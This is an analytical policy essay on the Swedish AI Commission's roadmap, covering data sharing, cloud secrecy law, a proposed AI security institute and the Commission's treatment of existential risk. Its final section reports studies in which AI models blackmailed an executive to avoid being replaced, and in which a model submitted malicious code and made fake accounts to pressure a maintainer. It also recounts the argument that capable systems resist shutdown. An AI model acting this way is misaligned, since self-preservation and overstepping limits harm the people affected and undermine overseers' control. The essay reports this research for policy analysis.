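On balance, the claim is plausible for public bodies as a description of Swedish rules as a whole, but it is unproven for the GDPR. Parliament can amend Swedish statutes if they are the cause, whereas correcting a cautious reading of EU law would require better guidance or court rulings. The inquiry that reports in 2029 should provide part of the answer, because the government asked it to survey how other countries, such as Sweden's neighbours, share non-public information between authorities under the same GDPR.

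### Finding data, and sharing less of it

Some of the Commission's proposals were more modest. Statistics Sweden would get 4 million kronor a year for a "data steward", an office that tells people and companies where to find public data. Public bodies would have to keep a plan of what data they hold and how they share it. The Commission also supported an earlier inquiry's proposals for compatible data systems. The government's *Nya krav på interoperabilitet vid datadelning inom den offentliga förvaltningen* has since proposed a law in that area.

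The Commission also wanted Sweden to lead in privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people learn from data while exposing less of it. Besides federated learning, it mentioned synthetic data, which imitates real records, and differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise to results so that they hardly depend on whether any one person is in the data.

These techniques deserved more space. Where they work, authorities can get some of the benefit of sharing without handing over the raw records, which would ease the conflict between privacy and usefulness. Yet the Commission proposed no separate budget for them, only that research on them be part of a larger grant for AI and cybersecurity.

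### Secret information in the cloud

An agency that uses an AI tool in the cloud usually sends information to an outside company. If the information is secret, this can count as disclosure, which requires an exception. Since 2023, chapter 10, section 2a of the OSL has allowed such disclosure when the company only stores or technically processes the information, unless disclosure is inappropriate in the circumstances.

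The Commission worried that a service that analyses information with AI may do more than "technical processing". It wanted the government to broaden the provision and to clarify when public bodies can and should use cloud services. Whether they should is a separate question from whether they can, because even a lawful transfer may make a public body dependent on a foreign company.

In 2026 the government adopted a cloud policy for public administration. E-hälsomyndigheten's *Månadsrapport omvärldsbevakning maj 2026* (2026) summarises the policy's aims as stronger security, fewer dependencies and better control over data. These aims conflict somewhat with the Commission's wish for easier access to cloud services, most of which are American.

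The government also ordered a legal analysis on 3 September 2026, in Regeringen's *En analys av tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen vid myndigheters användning av artificiell intelligens* (2026). The investigator is to report by 15 November 2027 on how the Swedish principle of public access to documents applies when authorities use AI and cloud services. Public access and secrecy both depend here on the term "technical processing", which means the same in section 2a as in the constitutional rules on public access. Under those rules, purely technical work on a document does not turn it into an official document that people can ask to see. If an AI tool does more than technical processing, an official who pastes in a confidential draft might both breach secrecy and create an official document.

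The Supreme Administrative Court has ruled that a document did not become official when colleagues at the National Audit Office wrote it together in an external cloud service, but there is no guiding judgment on AI. The investigator must examine whether the law needlessly hampers the use of AI and cloud services, but the government did not ask for a new version of section 2a. In December 2025, the government had told more than 100 agencies to report on how they could use AI better, so many of them will have to decide what they may send to an AI tool well before the investigator reports.

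## What did the roadmap say about AI security, safety and existential risk?

In the roadmap's chapter "AI and societal security", the Swedish word *säkerhet* again means both security and safety. A spy stealing a model is a security problem, while a model doing something its developers never wanted is a safety problem. Swedish readers can usually tell from context which meaning is intended, but in this chapter it is often unclear.

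The Commission's main proposal in the chapter was an institute for *AI-säkerhet*. The English version calls it an institute for AI security but has it publish an annual report on "AI safety issues", while the Swedish version uses the same word in both places. The Commission compared it to institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, all of which then used the name AI Safety Institute, but wanted to put the Swedish one next to a cybersecurity campus, with the armed forces and the intelligence services on its advisory council. The choice of meaning affects whom the institute would hire and what it would study, because an expert at finding intruders in a network doesn't necessarily know how to find out whether a model deceives its users.

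### Which threats did it list?

The Swedish AI Commission wrote that hostile states already use AI against Sweden. It considered disinformation one of the most obvious uses, because AI can produce large amounts of personalised text, sound and video. Disinformation campaigns can target elections, trust in institutions and the population's will to defend the country.

The Commission saw domestic threats from crime and extremism. AI makes it easier to deceive agencies and individuals and harder to detect financial crime. The police estimate that Sweden's criminal economy is worth 100 to 150 billion kronor a year. AI could also help lone extremists, whom the Security Service considers the main terrorist threat, plan attacks.

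The Commission said that weapons that kill without a human decision pose obvious risks, and regretted the lack of clear international rules. It warned that an attacker can make an AI system go wrong by changing data in ways no person would notice, which is especially dangerous in a self-driving vehicle. It also feared that automated defences might overreact to a supposed threat and escalate a conflict before anyone understood what was happening. The Commission listed this danger among the threats from hostile actors, although it is at least as much a safety problem.

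In its discussion of accidents, the Commission noted that seven in ten IT incidents reported to the civil contingencies agency in 2023 had causes other than attacks, such as mistakes and system failures. It presented AI here mostly as a help, for example in predicting natural disasters. The danger it discussed was that society comes to depend on technology that then stops working. The chapter's last page is the first to mention systems that keep working but pursue the wrong goal.

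The Commission also warned against dependence on foreign computing power. Three American companies hold two thirds of the European cloud market, and European companies hold 2 per cent. During the pandemic, solidarity between allies broke down over vaccines and protective equipment, and the Commission thought the same could happen with computing power.

This is a sensible list of ways people can misuse AI or come to depend on it, and parts of it have aged well. The Commission wanted more research on how attackers could use language models to write attack code and exploit weaknesses in software. By the summer of 2026, the government was giving agencies new tasks for much the same reason.

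The Commission also wanted the police and the military to use AI more. It said that a liberal democracy should not allow broad and uncritical use of such tools, and it trusted the AI Act's bans and high-risk rules to prevent such use. Elsewhere, the roadmap treats the Act mainly as a difficulty for companies. The government has since proposed a law to let the police and the Security Service use real-time facial recognition in public places.

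### Contingency plans, sovereignty and ethics

The chapter's best argument is that AI failures could be harder to work around than other computer failures. A hospital can return to paper records for a while if its computers stop working, but an agency that has handed most of its casework to AI may no longer have enough staff to do the work by hand, or even with ordinary software. It would then have to work in a fundamentally different way, concentrating on basic needs such as food, electricity and benefit payments. The Commission wanted laws that let agencies set aside ordinary rules in such a crisis, and national exercises that include AI failures.

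The Commission acknowledged that its main goal, more AI in essential services, would create this vulnerability. But it proposed no funding for its contingency proposals and let the government decide who should do the planning.

The Commission wanted anyone who runs an essential service to consider, before adopting AI, how it would affect Sweden's digital sovereignty, meaning the country's control over the systems and data it depends on. It conceded that a country of Sweden's size cannot be self-sufficient, and that a foreign cloud service can sometimes make society more resilient than a domestic data centre. A manager could therefore consider sovereignty and still buy an American service. The Commission also welcomed a 2023 law that lets an inspectorate block foreign investment in companies whose AI algorithms use sensitive personal data, but it did not want the reviews to deter useful investors.

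The roadmap briefly recommended that each sector write its own ethical guidelines for AI, in line with existing professional codes such as those for doctors and lawyers, and pay attention to children's rights. This would be quick and cheap, but such guidelines bind people only as far as their profession enforces them.

### The AI security institute

The institute was to be an independent authority whose main task was to research the risks of AI. Besides the annual report, which would include recommendations, it would write guidelines for the safe use and development of AI. It could host a testing laboratory, which the Commission included in its proposed investment in computing power. It would also work with similar institutes abroad and with the large companies that develop AI.

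The institute could take outside money for its research, and private donors could contribute to an attached research fund. Funders would have no say over methods, results or publication. That is a good rule, but the institute would still depend on companies for access to their models. The chapter gives it no legal power to demand access, so it would need a developer's permission to test a model before release, and the developer could refuse permission after an unflattering report.

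The Commission also wanted the institute to have a clear remit to speak up when its research shows that a risk is "imaginary or exaggerated" (*imaginär eller överdriven*). There is a case for this, since money spent on a false alarm is not available for a real danger. But the remit is hard to apply to systems that nobody has built yet. A test showing that today's model cannot copy itself to another computer does not show that next year's model will be unable to. For many of the most disputed risks, an honest institute could only report that it does not know. The Commission gave no matching instruction to speak up when people underestimate a risk, although the annual report could be used for that.

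The Commission asked for 30 million kronor a year to run the institute and 50 million for the research fund, which its cost table counts only once. It also asked for 50 million a year for research on AI and cybersecurity at Cybercampus Sweden, a national collaboration based at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm. Over five years this comes to 450 million kronor, about 4 per cent of the 11,507 million that all the proposals would cost. Cybercampus would get 250 million, and the institute and its fund would get 200 million, less than 2 per cent of the cost of all the proposals.

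Thirty million kronor a year would pay for perhaps twenty people. The British government gave the forerunner of its institute 100 million pounds (about 1.3 billion kronor) in 2023. Sweden would not need to repeat the British tests, and twenty good people could contribute a great deal to an international network. But the Commission's hope that the institute would help Sweden take "a leading role" in safe and reliable AI was optimistic given this budget.

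Replies to the consultation were divided. The graduates' union Akavia supported both the institute and the fund in *Remissvar AI-kommissionens färdplan för Sverige*. KTH, the institute's intended neighbour, endorsed most of the roadmap in *Färdplan för Sverige* (2025). The state-owned research institute RISE opposed the new authority and instead proposed a national research and innovation programme in applied AI security. It had already convened an alliance of public and private organisations. RISE would be well placed to win money from such a programme, and KTH stood to gain from the Commission's version, so neither is disinterested. A programme could start sooner than an authority, but it would not necessarily have to tell the public each year how serious the risks are.

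### What the government did instead

The government has not set up the institute. The February 2026 action plan from the Government Offices of Sweden does not include one, and no later decision appears to have created one. The plan lists money for establishing Cybercampus, but that money comes from a budget decision in the parliamentary year before the roadmap appeared. The plan does not mention the extra 50 million kronor a year.

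Existing bodies have taken on parts of the institute's work, mainly in security. The most important decision came on 9 July 2026, when the government told the signals intelligence agency, FRA, to coordinate national work against AI-driven cyber threats through its National Cyber Security Centre (Regeringen, *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet*, 2026). The centre also became Sweden's contact point for companies that make advanced AI models. The government explained that the newest models find software flaws much faster than before, which helps defenders but also leaves them less time to fix a flaw before someone exploits it.

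The July assignment gives AI companies a contact in Sweden, as the Commission wanted, but the centre is otherwise a poor substitute for the institute. Its assignment covers only cybersecurity, and it was to report orally to the Government Offices by 13 November 2026 and propose further work that fits its existing budget. A signals intelligence agency also has good reasons for secrecy, so it is poorly suited to assessing risk publicly.

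In September 2026 the government also assigned FRA and the armed forces to start developing an AI-supported national cyber defence. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *FRA and the Swedish Armed Forces to develop AI against cyber threats*, they too must work within existing budgets. Under the action plan, the defence research agency, FOI, is also to adapt its organisation to study new technologies for defence and security.

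Some of the research has received funding from elsewhere. The research foundation SSF is giving 60 million kronor to RESIST, a centre at Linköping University that will study how AI systems can withstand cyberattacks and technical failures. This is closer to what the institute would have funded, but RESIST is a research project with no duty to advise the government.

The government has not explained why it passed over the institute. It may dislike creating new bodies. In Försvarsdepartementet's *Meddelande om handlingsplan för cybersäkerhet och artificiell intelligens* (2026), a memo on an EU plan for AI and cybersecurity, the government warned that new coordination structures must not drain resources. The German government, by contrast, formally decided on 8 June 2026 to create such an institute, though its exact scope was still unsettled, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and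 Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

Sweden has therefore strengthened its defences against people who use AI to carry out attacks. None of these assignments expressly includes investigating whether an advanced model might act against the intentions of its developers and users. The EU's AI Office supervises such models under the AI Act, but Sweden has little expertise in government to judge what the AI Office or the companies report.

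### The passage on existential risk

The chapter ends with two paragraphs headed "AI – an existential risk?". The Commission wrote that technical progress may eventually lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some think could happen within a few years. It described AGI as software that can perform a wide variety of tasks and is significantly more capable than the systems of 2024. The leading models of late 2026 might already meet this definition, because it sets no threshold such as matching people at most kinds of work. The Commission also wrote that AGI would open enormous possibilities and need not be dangerous in itself.

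The Commission then summarised the argument that people could lose control of AI. In this argument, AI systems might develop a will of their own that differs from ours and come to see humans as a threat to their survival or goals. If they were also more capable than humans, we could not stop them. The English version states as fact that "AI systems develop a will of their own", but the Commission's original wording presents this only as how some people think the danger could arise.

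This is a weak version of the argument. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised a stronger one in *Superintelligence* (2014), which does not require the system to have a will in any human sense. Suppose a company tells a very capable system to earn as much money as possible. The system will earn less if someone switches it off, so a plan that prevents this works better than one that allows it. Almost any other goal gives the system the same reason to avoid being switched off, as well as a reason to acquire money and computing power. Developers would have to train the system to accept correction despite these incentives, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

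One can reasonably doubt this argument. Future systems may not pursue long-term goals so single-mindedly, or developers may discover the problem in weaker models and solve it in time. The Commission raised neither doubt, and turned instead to a remedy that some people worried about this risk had proposed.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, proposed that remedy in an open letter asking developers to pause training of the most powerful models for at least six months. The Commission reported the objection that a pause would only favour malicious actors, who would ignore it. This objection has some force against a voluntary pause but less against one that governments enforce, because training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips, which a criminal gang does not have. A rival state might have them, so a pause would depend on whether the great powers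 could agree and check on each other. Whether a pause would work has no bearing on how likely the catastrophe is.

Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology, signed the letter. He told the university magazine GU Journal in 2023 that a pause was not enough, but he hoped it would draw attention to the issue and give legislation time to catch up.

### How low is "very low"?

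The Commission accepted that people must take concerns about existential risk into account. But it regretted that parts of the public debate had focused on "speculative risks with very low probability", and it repeated that work on AI risks should rest on evidence.

The Commission gave no evidence that the probability is "very low". The only source in the passage is the open letter, whose signatories hardly thought the risk negligible. The Commission also conflated calling the risk speculative, which means we know little about it, with calling its probability very low, which implies we know something important about it. If the evidence is as thin as "speculative" suggests, the Commission had no good basis for such confidence about the probability.

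Some evidence on extinction risk from AI was available in 2024, but estimates varied. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, was 0.38 per cent.

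These figures are opinions, and nobody has a track record of forecasting events of this kind. The Commission could have cited the superforecasters in its favour. But their 0.38 per cent is about one chance in 260, which is very high for an event that would kill everyone.

Häggström uses a taxi ride to show why a low probability of disaster is not enough to dismiss a risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge with a family in the car, at a 1 per cent risk of killing them all. Any sane passenger would decline. The benefits of AI are much larger than five minutes saved, so the analogy does not prove that people should stop building it. Häggström was writing about AI in general, not the roadmap, but he plainly disagrees with the Commission's priorities. In *Why we need to curb the reckless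 race toward superintelligence* (2026), he calls AI the greatest single risk factor for the rest of the 2020s.

His university, Chalmers, objected in its consultation reply, *Yttrande angående betänkandet AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige*, that the roadmap lacks a thorough analysis of global AI risks and of the part Sweden could play in international safety work. The criticism seems right for the security chapter, which discusses neither research on how to make AI systems follow human intentions nor the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. The roadmap's passage on existential risk comes with no proposal.

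There is a fair defence of the passage, though the Commission's members seem to have said little in public to defend it. The government had asked mainly for measures to increase the use of AI. Fraud and cyberattacks were already hurting people in 2024, while loss of control was not, and an institute could have examined the harder question later. Fredrik Heintz, a member of the Commission and a professor at Linköping, made a related point about RESIST, saying that many risks are difficult to anticipate and that people realise what they need only once they are exposed to them (Linköping University, 2025). That supports starting with present harms, but it is also a reason to distrust a confident "very low", especially since people can't learn from a disaster that no one survives.

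Evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes part of the loss-of-control argument less speculative. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model learned that the company planned to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Models from every developer resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail in at least some versions of the experiment, and some noted in their reasoning that this was unethical. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a July test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was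 a real and unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, although the model often said, in answer to a separate question, that attacking would be harmful. So a capable model can pursue a task by means it can itself describe as harmful. But the blackmail took place in a contrived story, the July test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off, and the institute says that no harm resulted. Neither case is much evidence about the probability of extinction. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

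The Swedish government does not discuss AGI or loss of control in its 2026 strategy. Most of the strategy concerns public administration, competitiveness and other benefits of AI, and its section on security and defence treats AI mainly as a resource for defence and as a tool for criminals and hostile states. The government mentions existential risk once, writing that concerns about misuse, effects on work and "future existential risks need to be taken seriously". This sentence appears in a paragraph on digital inclusion, just before one about individuals needing guidance on how to use AI.

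The Commission had also treated the subject partly as a problem of public anxiety. It wanted the institute to help address people's concerns, and its impact assessment described public education as a way to manage worry about AI. Education is the right response if the worry is groundless, but if the danger is real, education will help people understand it without reducing it.
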